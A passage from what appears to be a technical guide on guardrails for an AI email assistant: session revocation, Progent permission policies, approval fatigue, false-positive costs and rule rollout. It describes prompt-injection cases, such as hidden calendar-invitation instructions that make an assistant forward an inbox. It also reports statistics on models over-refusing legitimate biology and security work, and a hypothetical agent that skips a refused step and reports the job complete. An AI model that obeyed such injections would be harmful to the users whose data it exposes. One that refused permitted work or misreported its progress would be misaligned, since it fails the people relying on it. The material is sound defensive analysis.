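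Limiting the feed's weight in this way is sensible because threat intelligence is the one input that Rose and colleagues expect an outside service to control. A false entry also lowers the score of every request it applies to, whereas a mistake about one employee's device affects only that employee.

The design dates from 2020 and isn't specific to AI agents. An assistant that has obeyed an injection still has the right identity and runs on an approved device, so it passes those checks. Its recent behaviour is more informative. Rose and colleagues describe a human-resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. An engine that evaluates each request separately could miss this, but one that keeps a record of earlier requests could raise an alert. The approval rule for calendar invitations also needs such a record, because sending a message is suspicious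 only after the assistant has read an invitation.

### Reaching sessions that are already running

A new restriction doesn't affect a session that is still running under the old rules. When an employee opens a mailbox, an identity service gives the email program an access token, a digital pass that the program presents with each request. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, the token lasts an hour by default, and the service normally checks the rules again only when the program renews it. If a company tightens a rule at 10:00, a program that got its token at 9:59 may keep its access until 10:59.

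Shorter tokens are the obvious remedy, but Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable and more annoying without eliminating the risk. It now uses continuous access evaluation, which works as follows:

1. An administrator revokes a user's sessions, and Entra sends a notice to services such as Exchange, which handles the user's email.
2. The program presents its old token to Exchange.
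3. Exchange rejects the token, although it hasn't expired, and tells the program to get a new one.
4. Entra checks the current rules and asks the user to sign in again.

Some changes take effect after a delay, even though the system is called "continuous". Urgent events, such as disabling an account or revoking its sessions, can take up to 15 minutes to reach every service. An ordinary change to an access policy can take up to a day, though Microsoft has cut this to two hours in some cases. In the 94-hour example from the section on lag, hourly collection saved at least 23 hours, but a company that then waited a day for its policy change would lose all the time it had saved. An administrator who needs a policy change to apply immediately also has to revoke the affected users' sessions.

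Coverage is also uneven. Microsoft began adding continuous evaluation to Power Platform, its tools for building business applications, only in January 2026. For programs that sign in under their own identity, continuous evaluation covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. The program's developer must opt in, and managed identities, whose passwords and keys Microsoft handles for the customer, aren't supported.

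The controls available for AI agents are even more limited. According to Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies*, a policy for an agent's own identity can only block the agent, based on its risk level. An administrator can't use such a policy to make an agent read-only or require approval. The policy also doesn't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, as the company's assistant does, so cutting off the assistant through the identity service could also cut off the employee.

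The risk level also lags behind an agent's activity. Microsoft compares that activity with the agent's normal pattern, but all of these detections are "offline", meaning that they happen after the activity. Microsoft also says that an administrator can raise an agent's risk level by confirming that it is compromised. An analyst can therefore act on a threat report once the company's own logs support it. The company must already have a policy in place, because Microsoft allows every access request from an agent by default.

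The open standard behind continuous evaluation is more flexible than Microsoft's controls for agents. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one service sends another when a session ends, someone's risk level changes, or the details in a token change. In one example, the message sets a user's role to "ro-admin", presumably a read-only administrator, so a service could reduce access without ending it. A message can also include a reason to show the user, which would reduce employees' confusion when a function stops working. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the foundation has approved the profile as a final specification.

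Revoking a token doesn't remove an invitation the assistant has already read. If the employee signs in again and continues the same conversation, the hidden instruction is still in the model's input. The company should therefore end the conversation too, or have the guardrail check each tool call against the latest rules.

### Progent: permissions that change during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call in this way. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. In their notation, a rule against sending email outside the company could look like this:

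`forbid send_email when { not (to match "@company\.example$") }, fallback request user inspection`

When a call is forbidden, the fallback determines whether Progent stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message that lets the agent try something else. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. An ordinary program makes the decision, so injected text can't make it grant an exception.

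The difficulty is writing a policy for each task. An LLM drafts the first policy from the user's request before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. As the agent works, the LLM proposes changes based on what the tools return, which may include an attacker's text. Progent therefore compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, then:

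- A(P′) ⊆ A(P) means that the change adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically.
- Anything else is an expansion and requires approval, even if the change also removes some permissions.

A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs more tools for these tasks, so the policy change requires approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox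 to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the LLM to propose permission to send email, the solver flags the change as an expansion.

The solver can't determine whether an expansion is justified. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an invoice service's old address has been retired and proposes a new one. The new address may be the correct replacement or a risky new source of data, and checking the rule's form can't easily show which. The paper concludes that at least one of the security checks has to use a learned model. Progent instead leaves the approval of expansions to a person or a fixed setting.

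Shi and colleagues tested the settings on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with injected instructions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes during the task | 2.5% |
| Every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Every expansion refused automatically | Slightly below 1.0% |
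| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from the first policy, which an attacker cannot influence. Automatic approval did better than a fixed policy on both security and task completion, because the policy could also narrow as the agent learned more. Shi and colleagues found that Progent kept task completion close to the undefended level. A simpler defence that removed whole tools lowered task completion, because it could not let an agent email one person without letting it email everyone.

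On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped these too. The benefit is smaller for models that already resist injection. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

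Progent doesn't protect against an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to favour the attacker's product. It also doesn't check text, so hidden instructions could still make the assistant invent a meeting. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hand-written policies are error-prone and that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the rules. The requirement for approval addresses the second problem only if somebody considers each request, rather than having it approved automatically.

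Progent also has generic policies, which apply to every task and would suit a restriction prompted by a feed. An emergency rule has to have the highest priority, because a higher-priority "allow" rule overrides a lower-priority "forbid" rule. Generic policies also stay fixed while a task runs, so the company would have to restart tasks already in progress for the new rule to cover them.

Later systems pay more attention to how new rules are made. *ActGov* (2026) builds its rules from tool specifications, ordinary tasks and records of failures, and checks each change with a solver. A company that reproduces a reported attack on an isolated copy of its assistant would have such a record. *SecureGARD* (2026) classes each tool call as ready, waiting or forbidden. An LLM proposes new rules in advance, and the system accepts a rule only if it fixes an observed error, preserves existing protections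 and passes tests on separate data. The system then freezes its rules. *SecureGARD* reports no successful attacks on three benchmarks and better task completion under attack than other defences. That is an impressive result on known tests, but if a new report exposed a gap, the frozen rules would require another round of updating.

### Three ways to deal with the calendar invitations

The company could hide all invitations from the assistant, block those that contain the reported text, or require approval for any message the assistant sends after reading an invitation.

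| Response | What it stops | What still gets through | Legitimate tasks it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all invitations | Every injection in an invitation, whatever its purpose | Injections in emails, documents and web pages | Summarising the day's meetings, finding a free hour, preparing for a call |
| Match the reported text | Exact copies, in any task | Reworded or translated versions | Almost none, apart from security staff discussing the attack |
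| Require approval to send | Messages that nobody has checked, however the attacker worded the instruction | False summaries, deleted appointments, data leaving by other routes, messages approved carelessly | Automatic tasks with nobody present, such as sending an agenda at 6 a.m. |

Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 tasks a day. It reads an invitation in 600 of them, and in 90 of those it then sends a message. Hiding invitations would disrupt 600 tasks a day, while the approval rule would interrupt 90.

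The company can reduce the requests for approval further by asking only about recipients whom the employee didn't name. If an employee writes "send Priya my schedule", the attacker didn't choose the recipient. "Send the notes to everyone at the meeting" should not count as naming the recipients, because the attendee list comes from the invitation and may include the attacker. If employees name the recipients of 70 of the 90 messages, 20 requests for approval remain each day.

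The rule also has to cover text saved from the invitation. If the assistant saves notes from an invitation and uses them in a new conversation the next day, the notes may still contain the instruction. The guardrail should mark both the notes and the original conversation, and require approval wherever the assistant uses either. "Sending" should include chat messages, shared file links and new invitations to outsiders, because each can carry the same file.

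I would be wary of hiding all invitations unless the reported attack causes serious harm without sending anything, for example by deleting appointments or inventing urgent ones. For the attack in this example, matching the text and requiring approval for unnamed recipients work well together, because the text match removes known copies before anyone has to judge them and the approval step covers variants the match misses.

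### Why people stop reading approval requests

At 90 requests a day, the company's employees see about 1,800 in a month of 20 working days. If one of these is an attack, someone who approves everything without reading is right 99.94% of the time. Employees get used to approving requests without reading them because almost all are harmless, so whoever receives the attack will probably have stopped checking. At 20 requests a day, the total falls to about 400 a month. Nearly all of these are still harmless, but each employee sees far fewer.

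Rose and colleagues warn more mildly that constantly asking people to prove their identity during normal work causes usability problems. Shi and colleagues likewise reject asking about every tool call because it would remove the benefit of having an agent. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy changes needed approval, which they consider a low burden, but the burden depends on volume. If each of the company's 2,000 daily tasks involved ten policy changes, 6% would mean 1,200 requests a day. Their finding that no attacks succeeded under human review also relies on the reviewer paying attention, which an employee may not do by the fiftieth request of the week.

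The cautious design in *ClawGuard* (2026) can add to the burden on users. Before a task begins, its LLM lists the domains, files and tools that the task needs, and the kinds of action that the user must see first. The LLM is instructed to ask the user, instead of allowing an action, when it is unclear whether the task needs it. This is safer for a single task, but vague requests are common in office work, and each one could produce more questions.

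A useful approval request shows the recipient, the attachment and the fact that the assistant has just read an invitation from outside the company, because "Allow this action?" alone doesn't give the employee enough information to decide. If no employee has a legitimate reason for an action, such as sending a file of passwords to a stranger, the guardrail should refuse it without asking.

The company can also test whether approval still works by running harmless simulated attacks and counting how many employees approve them, much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails. If most employees approve them, the rule interrupts work without providing much protection, and the company should narrow it or block the action outright.

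### Deciding when a restriction should end

Each temporary restriction needs a condition for ending it and a date on which someone reviews it even if that condition hasn't been met. The invitation rule could end once the guardrail strips hidden text from invitations and the reported attack, along with 20 new variants, fails on an isolated copy of the assistant with the rule's approval requirement switched off. Testing with the requirement on would show only that the restriction works, not that the company can do without it. The review could come after 14 days.

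Two weeks without a successful attack are not enough on their own to justify lifting the restriction, since the restriction may be stopping the attacks. The company should keep logging attempts, and if invitations with hidden instructions still arrive, it should keep the restriction until another defence can stop them.

Ending a restriction deserves more care than starting one, because a mistake gives the attacker another chance. Progent automatically accepts a rule that takes permissions away, but requires approval to remove that rule. A company that has suspended its assistant can restore reading first, then sending with approval, and finally normal use. It should also warn employees that access may not return immediately. Microsoft says that after an administrator re-enables a disabled account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it and Exchange takes 35 to 40,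 so an employee who tries immediately may think the block is still in place. The section on releasing and withdrawing rules covers how to automate expiry and rollback.

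## Estimating the cost of over-blocking

An employee who loses access to a mailbox will soon complain, but most false blocks attract less attention because they affect a few people at a time and each person sees only their own. A company therefore has to estimate the total cost of false blocks to judge whether a rule is worth having.

### Why a small error rate blocks so many people

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A new rule has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The rule stops 90 attacks, but it also blocks 0.1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, or about 1,000 a day. Its precision is 90 / (90 + 1,000), or about 8%.

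Catching the other ten attacks would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

| False-positive rate | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision | False blocks per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.1 |

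In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how well software can detect break-ins to computer systems, and that the rate it needs may be unattainably low. He illustrated the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people are so much more numerous.

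The figures in the table are also sensitive to the base rate of attacks. If the service received 10 attacks a day instead of 100, the rule with a 0.1% false-positive rate would block 111 legitimate requests for each attack it stopped.

Measuring such low error rates takes many harmless requests. If a rule flags none of 3,000 harmless requests, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.1%. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, the rule would have to flag none of about 30,000.

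### How errors accumulate

A defender who writes a rule for every new report soon has dozens, and their false positives add up just as those of automatically written patterns do. If each of n independent rules wrongly flags a share f of legitimate requests, the share that at least one rule flags is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 50 rules each block 0.02% of legitimate requests, the combined rate is about 1%. On the service above, each rule alone would block 200 legitimate requests a day, but together they would block almost 10,000.

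Real rules overlap, so the true figure is usually lower. If all 50 rules flagged the same requests, the total would still be 0.02%. The company should therefore test the whole collection on ordinary traffic and count the legitimate requests that each new rule blocks but existing rules don't. Once the collection reaches its limit, the company can make room for a new rule by narrowing or removing an old one.

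An agent faces the same problem within a single task, because the guardrail may check every document the agent reads and every tool it calls. If a task involves 50 independent checks and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms will interrupt about 4.9% of tasks. To keep interruptions to 1% of tasks, the false-positive rate of each check would have to be about 0.02%. A late interruption also wastes the work before it and can leave a job half done. For example, the agent may have cancelled a meeting but not yet told the attendees.

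The checks in one task are unlikely to be independent, since the agent may read the same document several times. Fewer tasks are interrupted as a result, but a task that is interrupted once will probably be interrupted again when the employee retries it.

### When a block is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a request is an attack, C the cost of blocking a legitimate request, and L the loss from letting an attack through. Blocking does harm only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Allowing the request does harm only if it is an attack, so its expected cost is p × L. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

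p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L)

For an average flagged request, p is the rule's precision. In the first case above, precision is about 8%, so blocking is worthwhile only if L is more than about 11 times C. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, L need only be slightly more than C.

The rule sets very different thresholds for different functions of the same assistant. Suppose a false block costs a company €5 in lost time. If an attack could redirect a €50,000 payment, the guardrail should block once the probability of an attack reaches 0.01%. If the worst outcome is a misleading summary that takes €50 of work to correct, it should block only above 9%. A single threshold for both would be far too strict for summaries or far too lax for payments.

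L should include only the loss that the block would prevent. If a person also checks every payment and catches nine out of ten fraudulent ones, the expected loss falls to €5,000 and the threshold rises to 0.1%. A company with other good defences can therefore block fewer people.

A rule can also pass this test overall while many of its blocks fail it. Suppose that, of the 1,090 flagged requests, the 190 with the most suspicious scores include 80 attacks and the other 900 include only 10. If an attack does 20 times the harm of a false block, blocking everything reduces net harm by the equivalent of 800 false blocks (90 × 20 − 1,000). Blocking only the 190 reduces it by 1,490 (80 × 20 − 110), because blocking the other 900 does more harm than it prevents.

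### Setting a threshold on Cloudflare's score

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a guardrail whose threshold the customer sets. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, gives each prompt a score from 1 to 99. A low score means the prompt is probably an attack, so raising the threshold blocks more prompts.

| Block scores below | Cloudflare's label | Expected result |
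|---|---|---|
| 20 | Conservative | Few false blocks, but subtler attacks may get through |
| 30 | Moderate | A good balance for most applications, in Cloudflare's view |
| 50 | Strict | More attacks stopped and more legitimate prompts blocked |

A team used to scales on which higher scores mean greater risk could easily write a rule to block scores above 80, and most of the prompts it blocked would be ordinary.

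The score isn't a probability, so before a company can use the break-even rule, it has to find out what share of prompts at each score are attacks. Cloudflare suggests starting with a rule that only logs prompts, at a threshold such as 40, and reviewing what it catches. Suppose an attack does 50 times the harm of a false block, which puts the break-even probability at about 2%. Reviewers find 30 attacks (6%) among 500 logged prompts with scores from 20 to 29, and two (0.4%) among 500 with scores from 30 to 39. Only the first share is above 2%, so the company should block prompts that score below 30.

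Cloudflare advises lowering the threshold if the log contains legitimate prompts and raising it if attacks get through. But a log of prompts that scored below 40 won't include an attack that scored 45. The team has to find such attacks by other means, such as tracing harmful tool calls back to the messages that triggered them.

Cloudflare also suggests challenging prompts of moderate risk, typically by checking that the visitor is a person. A challenge delays a legitimate user by only a few seconds, so C is much smaller and the company can use challenges at lower probabilities. They work best against automated attacks on a public chatbot. They would do little to protect the company's email assistant, because the attack arrives in a stranger's message and the user is a real employee who will pass the check.

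### Harmless prompts that contain attack words

False blocks affect some users more than others. Injection detectors tend to flag prompts that contain words common in attacks, which *InjecGuard* (2024) calls over-defense. It introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing such words, to measure the problem. Two advanced detectors, from Protect AI and Meta, labelled a harmless sentence as malicious when it contained the word "ignore". Protect AI's model was among the best on PINT, one of the attack tests that Agent Threat Rules also used. The model had learned to link the word directly to the malicious label, a shortcut that can help a detector score well wherever the word usually does signal an attack.

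Later guardrails have the same fault to varying degrees. In tests for *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite guardrail wrongly flagged 1.77% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%, and WildGuard's from 0.88% to 2.65%. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces, flagged none. Requiring more confidence before flagging a prompt won't always fix these errors, because WildGuard was over 99% confident in its one mistake among the prompts with two trigger words.

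The percentages imply only about 113 prompts in each group, or about 340 in total. A perfect result on 340 prompts shows that the error rate on prompts of this kind is probably below 0.9%. It can't show that the rate is below 0.1%, and even a 0.1% rate would block 1,000 people a day in the first example.

NotInject may also differ greatly from a company's own traffic. *CAPTURE* (2025) addresses this by placing the trigger words in harmless requests that suit a particular application, such as a programming assistant or a service for film fans. A company could do the same with language its employees often use, such as "ignore my last email" or an IT question about how to override a setting. Its test set should vary the form of requests as well as the words, since Sangfor's guardrail wrongly flagged most of the harmless role-play in its test.

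### How often Anthropic's classifiers refuse

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers for weapons-related requests. They are named after the "constitution" that their training examples follow, a written list of permitted and restricted content.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. It held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues cut this to about 1.74% in an improved version by greatly expanding the list of harmless topics, resetting the thresholds and varying the training data more. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations,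 or about 19 extra refusals.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs.

| Design | Share of production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on inputs and outputs | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads outputs together with inputs | 0.038% | 150% |
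| Cheap classifier first, expensive one for suspicious cases | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with a check on the model's internal activity first | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a fall of 87%, but the earlier figure came from a different model with different rules. The final system refused about a third less often than their own version of the older design. It refused more often than two of the alternatives did, but cost much less to run.

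The final system's refusal rate is low largely because of the second check. During a month of shadow deployment, the first check, which uses little compute, flagged 5.5% of traffic as suspicious. The second classifier cleared more than 99% of the flagged exchanges, so the first check would have refused 110 times as many exchanges as the whole system did if it blocked on its own. A company can copy this arrangement by having a sensitive rule send requests to a better detector instead of blocking them.

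Over-blocking can be a serious problem for a small group even when the overall refusal rate is low. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions. If the overall refusal rate were 0.05%, and chemistry made up 1% of traffic but accounted for every refusal, the system would be refusing 5% of chemistry requests. Setting detectors to the same average rate doesn't remove such differences. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their detectors to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, but the check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others.

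### Biologists and security staff in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. This fallback also covered cybersecurity and chemistry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's figure that it occurred in under 5% of sessions. The rate was evidently much higher for biologists. In an informal test, seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless exam questions. It blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test is small and its author is anonymous, but chance is very unlikely to explain 15 blocks out of 15.

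The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes similar complaints. It quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who said that the word "cancer" triggered the filter, and lists bug reports from people who wanted help with a security architect's résumé and laboratory-management software.

Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post related to her field. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that a request for secure code was enough to trigger the fallback, according to Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, so Suiche's example is a false positive by the company's own standard.

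Anthropic has since reduced blocks considerably. Fable 5.1, released in September, intervened in 85% fewer medical and biology questions, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that in early tests of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by 40%. If the two sets of figures can be combined, biology blocks are down to about 9% of their original level and cybersecurity blocks to about 16%. Anthropic says that 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's. If so, a better classifier could avoid more than half of the blocks in 5.1 without reducing safety, but the only evidence outsiders have for this is the company's own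 statement.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security flaws in his own product. By his account, it found one, which took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, points out that Anthropic's usage policy doesn't prohibit security research on systems a user owns, and that a block doesn't in itself mean the user broke the rules. The guardrail was therefore stricter than the access policy it was supposed to enforce. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on filters in ChatGPT and Claude, says that permission from a product's owner doesn't reliably prevent blocks either.

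The best measurement of how over-blocking affects security staff uses older models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from legitimate defenders in a US student competition, where teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These refusals came from the models' own training, not from a separate guardrail, but the effect on the user is the same.

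| Kind of prompt | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |
| Contains words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no such words | 11.2% |
| States that the user has authorisation | 21.8% |
| Makes no such statement | 11.6% |

Telling the model that a user was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. When Campbell and colleagues removed such statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this drop could be chance, since a model may answer a prompt on the second attempt that it refused on the first. But refusing more often in response to these claims is understandable, because attackers also claim to be authorised and a model can't check. A company that wants to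 exempt its security team should do so through the team's accounts, because an attacker can't get that exemption just by claiming authorisation in a prompt.

The 12.2% refusal rate is hard to interpret precisely because two sources define it differently. Campbell and colleagues count vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, while *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals and says the rate rises if vague answers are included. The comparisons between kinds of prompt are more useful than the total.

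### What a count of blocks leaves out

Two services with the same number of false blocks can do very different amounts of harm, because people might reword a question and carry on when using one but give up on the task when using the other. To estimate C, a company has to find out what a sample of blocked users did next.

Suppose it follows up the 1,000 false blocks from the first example:

| What the user did | Users | Minutes lost per user | Total minutes |
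|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded the request | 700 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Abandoned the task | 200 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Appealed, including the reviewer's time | 100 | 35 | 3,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.9 on average | 10,900 |

Users lose about 182 hours of work a day to the rule, and the fifth of users who gave up account for more than half of that. The rule makes about 11 false blocks for each attack it stops, so stopping an attack would have to save at least two hours of work to justify the rule. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, reduces C because many users still get a usable answer.

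These figures understate the harm of interrupting automated work. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused request, while an agent may fail without telling anyone. For example, an agent responding to a break-in could skip the step the model refused and report the job as complete. A company should make its agents record every refusal and pass the unfinished step to a person.

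Some users switch to other tools. The engineer in November finished his security check with GLM 5.3, an openly published model that anyone can run, according to Cornelißen. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs requests to different models, told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Employees might paste confidential text into a personal chatbot account that their company's security team can't see. The block count would then fall because people had left, and a manager could mistake the drop for an improvement.

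Appeals also take time, and not everybody can use them. To get an exemption from Anthropic's cybersecurity filters, techtipsy would have had to wait several business days, provide an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. This may be reasonable for a professional who tests other companies' systems, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants to fix one flaw that afternoon. Users also can't appeal a block they don't know about, so without notices few people complain, however often the filter is wrong. Fable 5 originally intervened without notice in some work on developing advanced AI models. Anthropic later admitted that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make each fallback visible and give API users a reason, as quoted on Simon Willison's weblog.

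Over-blocking may do the most harm when it leads people to turn the guardrail off. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture notes, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detection system. Employees who approve every request without reading it do much the same thing. If a department that receives 20% of the attacks switched off the rule in the first example, recall across the company would fall from 90% to 72%. A stricter rule that caught 95% of attacks but led that department to switch it off would catch only 76% across the company, less than the 90% the original rule would catch if every department kept it on.

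### Attackers who trigger the guardrail on purpose

Testers who measure false-positive rates assume that harmless requests vary naturally, but an attacker can deliberately make a guardrail flag someone else's requests and so deny that person the service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang et al., 2024) demonstrates two ways to do this. An attacker who can alter the victim's software or settings can add text to the victim's requests that the guardrail will mistake for an attack. Alternatively, an attacker who can influence the guardrail's training data can train it to flag something harmless.

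Outsiders can disrupt an email assistant more easily, because it reads what strangers send. A message that quotes a known attack could cause the guardrail to block every summary of the inbox it is in. The attacker doesn't need to fool the model and may even prefer an obvious attack, because the guardrail is more likely to catch it. Making the guardrail more sensitive makes ordinary injections harder but this kind of disruption easier.

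Several defences reduce the damage:

- The guardrail can remove the suspicious message and summarise the rest of the inbox, so that a stranger's email costs the employee only that email.
- It can record which source triggered each flag. A company should never suspend an employee's account because of text that somebody else sent.
- An alert can warn staff when one person's block rate suddenly rises or when many blocked requests share the same passage.
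- Staff can inspect the saved prompts, templates and settings that accompany every request. Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of manual inspection can remove the threat they studied.
- Before releasing a retrained classifier, the team can test it on harmless requests from each department and from its main suppliers. This may reveal some poisoned training data.

Removing a single message works for a summary but not for every task. If the assistant is comparing three suppliers' offers and the guardrail removes one, the employee could choose from an incomplete list without realising it. The assistant should state what is missing and where it came from, and let the employee open the original outside the assistant.

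### When many false blocks are worth accepting

The break-even rule can also justify blocking almost everyone. If a missed attack would do ten million times the harm of a false block, blocking a request is worthwhile when the probability that it is an attack exceeds about one in ten million. Under the rule, a service that received one such attack in every five million biology questions, and couldn't tell it from the rest, would be right to refuse them all.

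Anthropic defends its launch of Fable 5 on these grounds. It knew that the blocks would frustrate legitimate biologists, but judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. Blocking biology also let it release the model to everyone else. Without the blocks, many users might have had to wait longer for it. Anthropic set the wider safety margin for Fable 5 by the same reasoning.

Even a better classifier cannot always separate the two groups. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic could not determine the intent. It closed the accounts involved because the researchers had also hidden their location and the purpose of their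 work. A filter that checks one request at a time cannot detect that concealment, so it has to refuse more people to provide the same protection.

This argument is strong for requests that would give an attacker real help, but not for every request on the same subject. A high-school biology answer adds nothing to what a weapon-maker already knows, so L is close to zero however terrible the weapon would be. The argument is also weaker where attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards, as techtipsy says criminals do. A block then wastes legitimate users' time while the attacker uses the other model.

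Refusals can also add to the danger they are meant to reduce. *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude refused to read another AI agent's code during an investigation. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of safety screening for AI-designed genomes, asked several models to screen 100 harmless genetic sequences and 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71. A laboratory that relied on either model would have left more than half of the dangerous sequences unscreened. When the person asking is trying to prevent a catastrophe, C can be as large as L.

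## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a rule

A company can limit the harm from false blocks only if it finds them early. A good release procedure catches most of them before they affect anyone and restricts how many people the rest can reach. It has six steps:

1. Replay: run the new rule on stored traffic.
2. Inspection: read what the new rule matches that the existing rules don't.
3. Shadow mode: run the rule on live traffic and record what it would block.
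4. Staged rollout: let the rule block for a small share of traffic, then for more.
5. Monitoring: watch for false blocks, crashes and delays, and return to the earlier version if they pass a set limit.
6. Expiry or renewal: end the rule on a fixed date unless someone shows that it is still needed.

### How Cisco releases signatures and classifiers

Cisco never edits a guardrail that customers are already using. Each version is immutable, and a new version runs alongside the old one. Swanda and colleagues describe a central program that sends each customer's requests to the right version. Cisco moves customers to the new version gradually. If something goes wrong, it moves them back to the old version, which is still running unchanged.

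A team that edits its rules in place has to rebuild the old rules before it can restore them, possibly during an outage. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) lists this among the problems behind a 27-minute failure of Cloudflare's network. The plan for undoing the faulty rule required two complete builds of the rule software, which took too long.

At Cisco, a new signature passes through three environments:

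- In the internal environment, the team scans its stored prompts and reviews the differences, as described earlier.
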